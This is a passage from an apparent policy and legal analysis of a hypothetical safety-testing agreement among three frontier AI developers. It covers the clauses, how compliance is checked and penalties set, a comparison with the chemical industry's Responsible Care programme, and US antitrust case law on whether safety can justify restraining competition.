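2. No developer releases such a model until a shared evaluator confirms that the developer ran the agreed tests.
3. If one developer's model fails a listed danger test, all three developers hold comparable models until a fix passes the test.
4. Test results pass only through the evaluator, and the developers never exchange prices or launch dates.
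5. A developer that releases a model early pays a fixed penalty.

In the example agreement, holding a model means not releasing it. The developers may keep training and improving it, so the agreement restrains them less than coordinated pausing would. They also remain free to set their own prices and decide what to build.

Clause 2 requires the evaluator to confirm that the developer ran the tests, but not to judge whether the model is safe. A model that does badly on an ordinary test can still go on sale, and only a failure on one of the listed danger tests leads to a hold. Letting the evaluator judge each model as a whole would have given an outsider broad power over the developers' products.

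Clause 4 protects most commercial secrets. If A's model fails, the evaluator tells B and C which danger test it failed, but not its other scores or when A had hoped to release it. B still learns that A's next product will be late. No wording can prevent that, because B has to know about the failure to hold back its own model.

The contract has no clause on whether B and C must still comply if A cheats. Under ordinary contract law, a serious breach by A would usually entitle them to stop complying. The penalty gives them a milder response, so one early release does not have to end the agreement.

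### Checking compliance

The evaluator has to know that the developer ran the agreed tests in full, for long enough, and on the model it is about to release. The last point is the easiest to check. When testing begins, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. The evaluator later compares this with the fingerprint of the version the developer wants to release, which it can do without a copy of the weights. If the two match, the developer has not swapped the model.

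The quality of the tests is harder to check from outside. A could run every test on the list but word the questions so poorly that the results understate what the model can do. Evaluators working inside the company could notice this. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pacing. According to The Indian Express, he said the evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, access badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. When METR worked at Anthropic, the company redacted much of what METR found most informative, which suggests that the contract should specify evaluators' access in advance.

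Written risk reports would be a weak basis for a binding agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law while keeping its own separate policy.

Still, the example agreement is much easier to verify than a limit on the speed of AI progress. The New Indian Express compares such limits with past arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering users' questions. A product release, by contrast, is public, so B will know within hours if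 A has released a model without the evaluator's confirmation.

B and C also have to trust the evaluator. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system stop them from picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. If all three developers share an evaluator, none of them can pick a more lenient one, but the evaluator depends on them for its income. They could reduce the resulting pressure on it by paying several years' fees in advance.

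Developers could easily object to existing evaluators because of their ties to a rival. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, complains that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The link to METR is indirect and does not show bias. The payment to Accenture is a more serious problem for a shared evaluator, because Anthropic's rivals could reasonably refuse to let a company with such a large Anthropic contract decide when they may release their products.

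The evaluator also needs enough staff. If A, B and C each release four covered models a year and each model takes eight weeks to test, the evaluator has 96 weeks of testing to follow every year, an average of nearly two models at a time. If one of them releases four models in five weeks, as Google did that autumn, the evaluator has at least four to follow at once. An overstretched evaluator either confirms tests it has not properly examined or keeps finished models waiting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, could enforce a legal condition on release only as far as its capacity allowed. The paper adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government evaluator might be faster and more independent than new private ones.

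### Setting the penalty

Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. No government enforces the agreement between A, B and C, so clause 5 has to provide the penalties.

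The penalty deters a breach if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain. Suppose A would earn an extra $40 million for each week it releases ahead of B and C. It would gain $200 million by releasing five weeks early. Everyone can see an early release, so a penalty a little above $200 million should be enough. Faked tests are harder to detect. If the contract treats a release after faked tests as early, and the evaluator catches only one fake in four, the penalty has to exceed $800 million.

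A fixed sum is simple to apply because nobody has to work out what the breach was worth. But a company with an unusually valuable model may treat it as a fee. A company that expected to earn $1 billion from an early release could pay $800 million and still come out ahead. The developers cannot prevent this by choosing an enormous sum, because American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from the breach.

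The penalties could go to a safety research fund with no ties to the developers or the evaluator. If A's penalty went to B and C instead, they would profit from accusing A, and if it went to the evaluator, the evaluator would profit from finding A at fault. The developers could also deposit the money when they sign, so that a company that breaks the agreement can't delay the penalty by refusing to pay.

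### Eight weeks with nothing to test

The first problem arises when B runs every agreed test in three weeks and finds nothing wrong. Under Clause 1, B must still wait five more weeks. Customers go without a better model, and the public gains nothing unless someone uses the extra weeks to look for dangers the agreed tests don't cover.

If a company finishes the listed tests before the agreed testing period ends, the developers could require it to open the model to outside attackers for the remaining weeks. This is better if the list of tests is likely to be incomplete, as it probably is for a new kind of model. For a modest update, the evaluator could reasonably be allowed to approve an early release once the tests are complete. But a company would then again gain by finishing sooner, and the evaluator would have to distinguish efficient testing from hurried testing.

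The developers must also agree on when the eight weeks begin. If B can start the clock with an unfinished checkpoint, it can spend the eight weeks completing the model and release a version that nobody has tested. If every change restarts the clock, B has a reason to ignore a fault it discovers in week seven, because fixing it would mean waiting another eight weeks. A better rule would start the clock when the model is finished and let B make safety fixes without restarting it, as long as B repeats the tests that each fix could affect and gives the evaluator a new fingerprint.

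### A dispute over comparable models

Suppose company A's model fails a danger test by breaking into a simulated corporate network without help, and company B has a model almost ready for release. B argues that its model is not comparable to A's because it took half as much compute to train. A replies that the two models score almost the same on programming problems. Both statements are true, but each company has chosen the measure that suits it.

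The evaluator cannot settle this with a better overall measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The evaluator only needs to know whether B's model can break into a network, and even a good measure of general ability might not show that.

Giving B's model the same test would be simpler. B would hold its model during the test, for, say, ten days, and could release the model if it passed. The model might pass only because the testers failed to bring out the ability, so the evaluator should use the methods that exposed it in A's model. Clause 4 allows this because A's methods reach B's model only through the evaluator.

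Retesting also makes the clause harder to abuse. Suppose C has fallen well behind and doesn't expect to sell its latest model. If that model fails a danger test, and "comparable" means at least as capable, A and B have to hold their much better products. C would lose almost nothing and gain time to catch up. But if A and B can clear their models in ten days by retesting them, C has little to gain.

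Clause 3 doesn't specify whose fix has to pass. If B and C have to wait for A's fix, A controls how long its competitors stay off the market, and it may not hurry if its own model has other problems. It would be fairer to end the hold for each model when that model passes, with or without a fix. The evaluator could still share A's fix with B and C if A agreed, which would save them the work of finding their own.

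### A developer that never signed

A fourth developer, D, releases a model as good as A's after three weeks of testing, while A still has five weeks to wait. As the case of Cedar showed, the agreement can survive this only if D takes few customers from the members.

It also depends on how far behind D is and how long the members wait. Amodei says American frontier models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. A developer six months behind cannot catch up during an eight-week wait, but a hold under clause 3 has no time limit. If a hold lasted seven months, D could sell a model as good as the ones its competitors were holding. The members might therefore want the evaluator to review any hold after a month or two.

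The developers could add a clause that suspends the agreement whenever an outsider, such as D, releases a comparable model without the agreed tests. This would protect their sales but let D decide when the agreement applies. A narrower exception would drop the eight-week minimum and keep the agreed tests and the danger tests. A would then lose only the time its tests take, and the public would keep the most useful part of the agreement.

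The members could also invite D to join on the same terms. D might refuse, since it gains customers while the others wait. Pressuring D, for example by asking cloud companies not to serve it, would add to the members' legal risk. Amodei's answer is to regulate all US frontier companies, which he wrote "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative.

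### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried to set their own safety standards. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989, after a few disasters had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The most damaging was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe, and AI increasingly fits that description.

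The association required its members, about 180 companies, to adopt Responsible Care, which included ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. But the codes did not say how much a company had to achieve. For example, one code required companies to keep reducing waste but let each company set its own target. King and Lenox observe that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

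Enforcement was weak too. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone for this when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute the lack of penalties partly to antitrust rules, which often limit how competitors can punish one another.

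King and Lenox tested two predictions about such a programme. Some scholars expected informal pressure to be enough, because companies would want to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers, gradually adopt the programme's values and learn better methods from other members. Others expected the programme to fail without penalties, because careless companies would join to improve their image and members would adopt the codes on paper without doing the work. Membership could even make things worse, because careful and careless companies would look alike.

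King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with companies outside the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox later said the research covered 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong informal pressure, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. A manager at Georgia-Pacific, one of the members, answered that her company believed in the programme's goals. That may well be true, but it does not show that the programme changed what members did. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had also found collective action problems in Responsible Care.

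The comparison with AI is limited, partly because three developers can watch one another more easily than 180 chemical companies can. King and Lenox note that a small group is also more likely to have a member that values the common benefit enough to bear most of the burden. The risk of a rare disaster, unlike pollution, may leave no yearly record for researchers to compare. But Responsible Care has the same weaknesses as the voluntary promises AI developers have made since 2023, in which each company sets its own targets and faces no penalty for missing them. The evidence therefore supports keeping clauses 2 and 5, even though they make the agreement harder to negotiate.

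Responsible Care itself moved in that direction. Nick Basta later wrote in the trade magazine Chemical Processing that it had mandatory compliance and auditing.

King and Lenox contrast the early programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In the example agreement, the evaluator could report that A had skipped its tests, and A would owe the penalty, but nobody could order A to take its model off the market.

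## When coordination between rivals becomes an unlawful agreement

A court hearing a challenge to the example agreement would first ask whether A, B and C had agreed to anything, and then whether their agreement restrained competition unreasonably. The Supreme Court has long applied Section 1 of the Sherman Act only to unreasonable restraints, as Holland & Knight explains, although the text forbids every contract or conspiracy in restraint of trade. A, B and C clearly agreed, because they signed a contract. Most of what real developers have done about safety involves no such contract, so a court could decide a case against them on the first question alone.

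### Whether there is an agreement

As the case of Ash and Birch showed, rivals that separately adopt the same testing period have not made an agreement, even if each knows what the other is doing.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that such parallel conduct alone is not enough. Telephone customers had sued the large regional phone companies, which had mostly stayed out of one another's territories after Congress opened local service to competition. The customers inferred an agreement from this and quoted the head of one company, who had said that competing in another's territory might turn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court dismissed the case before the customers could demand internal documents, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. *Enabling Frontier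 Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites *Twombly* in arguing that a lab that pauses entirely by its own choice is unlikely to break the law.

Rivals can make an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema business wrote to eight film distributors, and each letter named all eight as recipients. He asked them to let cheaper cinemas show their best films only if those cinemas charged at least 25 cents and did not run the films in double bills. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had talked to one another, but the Supreme Court found an agreement. Each distributor knew that the others had the same proposal, and each risked losing business if it imposed the terms alone but stood to profit if they all did.

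This reasoning could count against AI developers. In the earlier example, Ash lost money by testing fully if Birch did not, and came out ahead only if both did. If developers A, B and C all lengthened their tests in the same month, a plaintiff could argue on the same grounds that none would have done so without an understanding. A developer could answer that it had its own reasons, such as an alarming test result.

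A shared evaluator could play the same part as the cinema manager. Suppose it sends A, B and C a proposal for an eight-week minimum that names all three as recipients, and each accepts. A court could find that the developers had agreed with one another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The evaluator is the hub, its dealings with each developer are the spokes, and the developers' understanding that all of them will take part is the rim. Without a rim, the evaluator just has a separate contract with each developer. The evaluator would therefore face much less legal risk if it published a recommended minimum for anyone to use and tested each developer's models under a contract that did not depend on the others.

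Companies can also signal to rivals in public. In 2004, the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call how his company would end its price war with the other publisher, and when it would resume the price war. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares civil antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The FTC did not have to show that the rival had accepted, because it relied on a separate statute against unfair methods of competition. Private parties cannot sue under that statute, so an invitation carries less financial risk than an agreement.

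Anthropic also made a conditional statement in June 2026, when it said it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it named no dates or terms, and it wanted policymakers and researchers to take part in the discussion. It would have taken a much larger legal risk by announcing that it would test for eight weeks from March if Google did too.

The consumer lawsuit over the alleged slowdown will test when public statements amount to an agreement. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite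 the July letter, whose signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for rules.

The complaint looks weak under *Twombly*, at least from these reports. Four people can agree that an industry should slow down without promising one another to do so, and none of them publicly named a model or a number of weeks. The July letter helps the plaintiffs more, since it suggests that each company would gain from slowing only if the others did too, as in *Interstate Circuit*. The private talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave three of the companies an opportunity to agree, but don't by themselves show that they did. No court appears to have ruled on the complaint by early December.

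### How a court judges an agreement

Once a plaintiff proves an agreement, the court must decide how closely to examine it. Courts usually apply the per se rule when competitors fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. The defendants then lose without a chance to justify the agreement. The rule saves courts from examining every cartel's justifications, but it means they will sometimes condemn an agreement that did no harm.

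Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or reducing output. The defendants must then show that it also benefited competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Courts can also use an abbreviated inquiry, often called a "quick look", when the harm to customers is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. The court skips the detailed market study and asks the defendants to justify the agreement straight away. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a lower court had used this shortcut too readily. The association had restricted how dentists advertised discounts and quality. The Court thought the restrictions might protect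 patients, who find it hard to compare dentists.

The leading case on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which governs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court said it would ordinarily condemn such a limit per se, but it made an exception because colleges must agree on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players, to offer competitive football at all. It applied the rule of reason instead, and the NCAA still lost. Colleges could play football without limiting broadcasts, and the Court did not need an elaborate market study before it demanded a justification.

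A, B and C would struggle to use that exception, because each can build and sell a model without the others. They would have to argue that a frontier model is not a proper product until someone independent has tested it, although companies already sell such models. A better argument, which Felstead also finds in *Board of Regents*, is that courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar kinds of arrangement. Judges have plenty of experience with output limits but hardly any with agreements to test AI for dangerous capabilities.

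### Naked and ancillary restraints

Antitrust law distinguishes naked restraints, which only limit competition, from ancillary restraints, which support legitimate joint work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), an appliance retailer and a home-improvement retailer had built a store building together and agreed not to sell certain of each other's products there. The agreement limited competition, but it also made each company more willing to invest in the shared site, since the other could not use the site to take its customers. The appeals court said that the rule of reason normally applies when companies cooperate productively in this way.

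A, B and C also pay for a shared evaluator, agree on a list of tests and may share fixes. The legal question is whether the limits on release serve this joint work or are the main reason for it. If the evaluator needs three weeks to test a model properly, a rule against releasing the model in the meantime serves the testing. But the companies may have hired the evaluator mainly to make sure that nobody released a model before week eight. A non-undercutting agreement can be seen as this second kind of arrangement because its purpose is to stop rivals from gaining by testing less.

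The contract's wording can affect which description seems more natural. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would see the second quite differently. But better wording would not help A, B and C much if the contract still kept their models off the market for the same eight weeks.

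### Exchanging sensitive information

Competitors can violate Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree to limit output. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another on request what they had most recently charged particular customers. They had not agreed on a price, but the Supreme Court held the exchanges unlawful because they kept prices close together in a market with few sellers. In *United States v. Gypsum* (1978), the Court said that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, because they can make markets work better. Recent, detailed information about future plans is the most legally risky to share, especially in a market with few companies, while old, public averages are fairly safe.

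The frontier AI market has few companies, so what they share with each other matters a great deal. One developer can warn another about a jailbreak without revealing its own prices or plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likewise distinguishes technical threat information from discussions of release timing, training investment or the pace of innovation, which come closer to decisions on output and strategy. A detailed safety report on an unreleased model can fall into both categories. Felstead warns that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model may be able to infer market-sensitive information. The company might work out when its rival will launch and decide that it need not cut its own prices until then.

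### Felstead's comparison of pausing designs

Felstead applies these rules to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Design | What links the developers | Exposure under Section 1, as Felstead sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause required by law | Nothing, as each obeys the law | None |
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure only | Little |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Each must pause when another's model fails | Real, but the developers could argue for the rule of reason |
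| Pausing agreement | Direct promises to one another | High, and the per se rule may apply |

The auditor design is easier to defend if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests with no discretion. The developers could then argue that they stopped work because of a danger, not because a rival decided they should. But Felstead calls this design only "more defensible", because the developers still restrain one another. Their promise to pause when another developer's model fails is the agreement between rivals that forms the "rim" in a hub-and-spoke case such as *Interstate Circuit*.

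The example agreement combines the two riskier designs. Its evaluator has the auditor's role, but A, B and C also make promises directly to one another, as in a pausing agreement. It restrains only releases, so it is milder than either design. That might not help them much in court, because customers seldom notice delayed training the way they notice a withheld product.

### The five clauses, from least to most exposed

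Clause 4 carries the least legal risk. It sends test results through the evaluator and bans exchanges of prices and launch dates, which prevents the kind of conversation that created the legal problem in *Container*. B still learns from a hold that A's next model will be late. Passing that information through an evaluator does not by itself make the exchange lawful, because companies can collude through an intermediary. The best defence is that B receives only what it needs to comply.

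Clause 2, which requires the evaluator to confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests, resembles certification. Competitors often agree on technical standards, and courts usually judge such agreements under the rule of reason. One unnamed antitrust expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standard-setting organisation might deal effectively with AI safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

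In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire-safety association and had them vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to exempt this from antitrust law. The Court explained that courts tolerate private standards when associations base them on expert judgement and use procedures that keep out biased interests. Clause 2 is therefore safer if independent experts choose the tests and any developer can use the evaluator on the same terms. If A, B and C chose the tests themselves, they could favour their own methods over those of D, the developer outside the agreement.

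Clause 5, the penalty for early release, sets no limits of its own, so its legal risk depends on the rule it enforces. If it penalized developers only for skipping tests, it would be about as defensible as clause 2. But as written, it also penalizes a developer that finishes its tests and starts selling in week four, which a plaintiff would call a fine for competing.

Clause 1, the eight-week minimum, directly limits when a product can reach customers and applies to every covered model, whether or not anyone finds a problem. Clause 3, the collective hold, may require a developer to withhold a model that has passed all its own tests because a rival's model failed. The hold applies less often than the eight-week minimum, but it has no time limit, so clause 3 is the most exposed as written. If B could clear its model by passing the same test within ten days, as suggested earlier, the hold would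 last only as long as there was a specific doubt about B's model, and clause 1 would probably become the most exposed.

### Whether eight weeks is a standard of quality or a limit on output

The best argument for clause 1 is that it sets only a standard of quality. A, B and C may still sell as many models as they like, to as many customers as they like, at any price, provided someone has spent eight weeks looking for each model's dangers. Customers cannot easily check this themselves, just as patients cannot easily compare dentists, so a common minimum may make them more willing to buy. The clause need not reduce the number of models either. If A finishes a model every 12 weeks, it releases about four a year whether it tests each for three weeks or eight. Any standard keeps some products off the market, as the Court accepted in *Allied Tube*.

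A plaintiff would begin with developer A, which passes every test in three weeks and then has to wait five more to release its model. If A has a new model every 12 weeks, its customers would spend five weeks of each cycle, about 42 per cent of the time, using a model that A could already have replaced. The leading developers compete partly by releasing models first, and clause 1 removes much of that competition among companies that hold most of the market.

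Courts and enforcers have objected to agreements on timing. The FTC challenged Detroit car dealers that had agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and most evenings. The dealers could still sell as many cars as they liked, but in 1992 an appeals court upheld the finding that their agreement was unlawful. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American car makers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and settled the case without a trial. A, B and C could fairly reply that the car makers delayed pollution controls, whereas they themselves would delay a product to make it safer. But both cases show that an agreement can limit competition without limiting sales.

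The output argument is probably stronger against clause 1 as written. Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the plaintiff could point to an obvious less restrictive alternative, allowing release once the evaluator confirms that the agreed tests are complete. The companies could strengthen their case by requiring eight weeks of actual testing, such as attacks by outside experts, and by showing that shorter tests miss serious faults. They would still have to persuade the court that safer products count as a benefit to competition, which the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* makes difficult.

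### Why a workable agreement is easy to prove

The features that make a pause effective also establish that an agreement exists, a problem Felstead calls "the real quagmire." The same is true of the contract between A, B and C. Their signatures commit them to the plan, but also show that they agreed. B needs notice of a failed test to know when to hold its model, but that notice creates a record that B acted on news about a competitor. The evaluator's reports let each developer trust the others, and would let a plaintiff show week by week that they all complied. The penalty removes much of the gain from cheating, but is hard to explain unless A had promised its rivals not to release early.

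The companies could try to leave these features out by agreeing over dinner that eight weeks sounds sensible, writing nothing down and checking nothing. But an unwritten understanding still counts as an agreement under Section 1, and messages or witnesses might reveal it later. Secrecy would also make the companies look like an ordinary cartel. As the earlier example showed, a bare promise leaves each lab better off if it undercuts the other, so the companies could run much of the legal risk and get little extra testing.

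The detailed contract proves the agreement, but it can also help to defend it, an advantage that Felstead's point leaves out. Objective tests and an independent evaluator make it more plausible that the parties care about safety, and a narrow trigger shows that they restrained competition no more than they had to. These terms help only if the court is willing to hear a justification. Under the per se rule it would not be, and the contract would only prove the plaintiff's case.

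### What a violation can cost

A violation of Section 1 can be a crime. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. Prosecutors can instead seek a fine of up to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and it generally reserves them for clear cases such as secret price fixing. It would be unlikely to prosecute executives over a published safety contract with an outside evaluator, although the statute does not rule this out.

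Civil claims are the bigger danger. The Justice Department can ask a court to stop the conduct, and the FTC can order a company to stop it. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under state antitrust law. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, and those who win under federal law receive three times their proven loss (treble damages) plus their legal fees. Private plaintiffs and states can sue over a safety agreement even if federal agencies decide to leave it alone. This limits the value of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue.

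Suppose A, B and C have 50 million subscribers between them, and a court finds that the agreement made each subscriber overpay by $1 a month for a year. The loss is $600 million, and the damages are three times that, or $1.8 billion. Each company is liable for the whole amount and has no right under federal law to make the others contribute, so each has a strong reason to settle early. The possible damages are more than twice the $800 million needed in the earlier example to deter a developer from faking its tests. A developer might therefore worry more about being sued for keeping the agreement than about having to pay for breaking it.

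The loss would be hard to prove, however. The subscribers would have to show how much getting a model a few weeks sooner would have been worth to them, and courts do not award damages based on guesswork. D would have trouble suing over the delay, which does it no harm because it wins customers while A, B and C wait. It could have a claim if the members used their standard to shut it out of the market.

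### Whether legal uncertainty deters cooperation

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most forms of safety collaboration, such as joint testing and sharing incident reports, under the rule of reason. But a company's lawyers may advise against collaborating, because years of litigation are expensive even for the winner. The consumers sued only six days after Amodei's essay, so developers risk being sued even if this lawsuit fails.

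The most specific evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation concerns distillation, copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Just Security quotes testimony by the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, who said that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Members would all benefit from stopping distillation, so commercial rivalry does not explain their silence very well. But he represents companies that would benefit from legal protection, and sharing evidence about an outside attacker is quite different from agreeing on release conditions.

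The rest of the evidence is weaker. The Just Security article says that employees of leading developers often blame in-house lawyers for the lack of cooperation, but its sources are unnamed people in private discussions. It also cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious legal teams would block most contact between employees of rival companies. Also in 2024, according to Felstead, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. The Justice Department and the FTC had found a similar problem in 2014, when some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. That finding is more convincing because it comes from the enforcers, who had no reason to exaggerate the reach of their own rules.

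There is also evidence that antitrust law deters developers less than they suggest. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said on 17 September that frontier laboratories could have a meeting if they wanted one, but that none had asked. A company held back mainly by legal doubt might have asked by then. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Both reports could be true if the companies went to a different agency, or to the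 Justice Department after Woodward spoke.

There is fairly good evidence that antitrust worries discourage some exchanges of security information, but much weaker evidence that they discourage agreements on testing. No developer has publicly described drafting such an agreement and dropping it on legal advice, and the Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also discourage the companies from cooperating. Legal uncertainty is also not the only legal obstacle. A lawyer who told A, B and C not to sign clause 3 as written might be sure that it was unlawful, in which case clearer guidance would help them only if it also changed what the law allows.

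## Whether safety can justify limiting competition

A, B and C would tell a court that their agreement protects people from dangerous models. A plaintiff could concede this and still ask the court to strike the agreement down. The plaintiff would argue that courts applying the rule of reason count only benefits to competition, and that safety is a benefit to society rather than to competition. On this view, an agreement that substantially limited competition and did nothing to improve competition would be unlawful even if it made the public much safer.

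The Supreme Court accepted most of this argument in three cases between 1978 and 2021, about engineers, dentists and college athletes.

### Engineers, dentists and athletes

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges and factories. Its code of ethics forbade them to give a client any price information until the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972. The society replied that price competition would push engineers into cheap, careless work that endangered the public.

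The trial judge condemned the rule without deciding whether price competition had ever led to unsafe buildings, and in 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that he did not need to decide. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that it is. The Court called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also said that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. Cars, medicines, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if they are badly made. An industry that believes it needs special treatment, the Court said, should ask Congress for it.

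In the dentists' case, insurers in the 1970s wanted to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, so they asked dentists for X-rays to check what each patient needed. The Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson, so insurers there had to check claims in more expensive ways or not at all. The Federation argued that X-rays alone are a poor basis for diagnosis and that patients would miss treatment they needed.

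The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the dentists' defence in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The defence failed on the law because it repeated the engineers' claim that customers with full information would make dangerous choices. It also failed on the facts, because the FTC had found no evidence that insurers' use of X-rays had harmed anyone. The dentists' motives were not purely medical, since one of the Federation's founders had told colleagues in 1974 that they were fighting "an economic war".

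In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits on the education-related benefits that colleges could offer them. According to Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Reaffirms that Social Benefits Cannot Trump Competition*, the NCAA argued that courts should not apply the rule of reason to its limits because amateur sport serves the aims of higher education. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. The law firm O'Melveny quotes its statement that there is no "special dispensation" for restraints that serve important social objectives. The Court also agreed with the lower courts that the NCAA could have achieved any competitive benefit with much less restrictive rules, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*.

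*Alston* leaves a little more room for social aims than that passage suggests. The lower courts had let the NCAA argue that some fans prefer amateur sport to professional sport, so limits on pay could widen those fans' choice. Wider choice counts as a benefit to competition even though, here, it comes from a social ideal. The NCAA lost because it didn't need these particular limits to keep those fans. A, B and C would need to argue similarly that their agreement gives customers something they want and could not otherwise get.

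### Safety as part of what customers buy

Companies can compete on safety. In the engineers' case, the Court listed safety with quality, service and durability among the things that competition normally improves. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one less likely to leak its files, so a developer can win the bank's business by testing for leaks. If an agreement makes a product safer in a way customers value, a court can count that in the agreement's favour.

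But if developers already compete on safety, that also helps the plaintiff, because the law presumes that competition will produce enough of it. A, B and C cannot answer that competition makes them careless, because the engineers made the same argument and lost. They need to show that something prevents customers from choosing well and that their agreement fixes it.

The most plausible obstacle is that customers cannot see how thoroughly a developer tested its model. Suppose a hospital would pay $100 a month for a well-tested model and $40 for a badly tested one, but cannot tell them apart. If it thinks the chances are even, it will pay at most $70. If the well-tested model costs $80 to supply, its developer will stop offering it. Only badly tested models will remain, and once the hospital realises this, it will pay no more than $40. With a certificate it trusts, the hospital could buy the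 well-tested model for $90, and both sides would be better off. An agreement that provided such a certificate would increase what the market offers, which is the sort of benefit that courts recognise.

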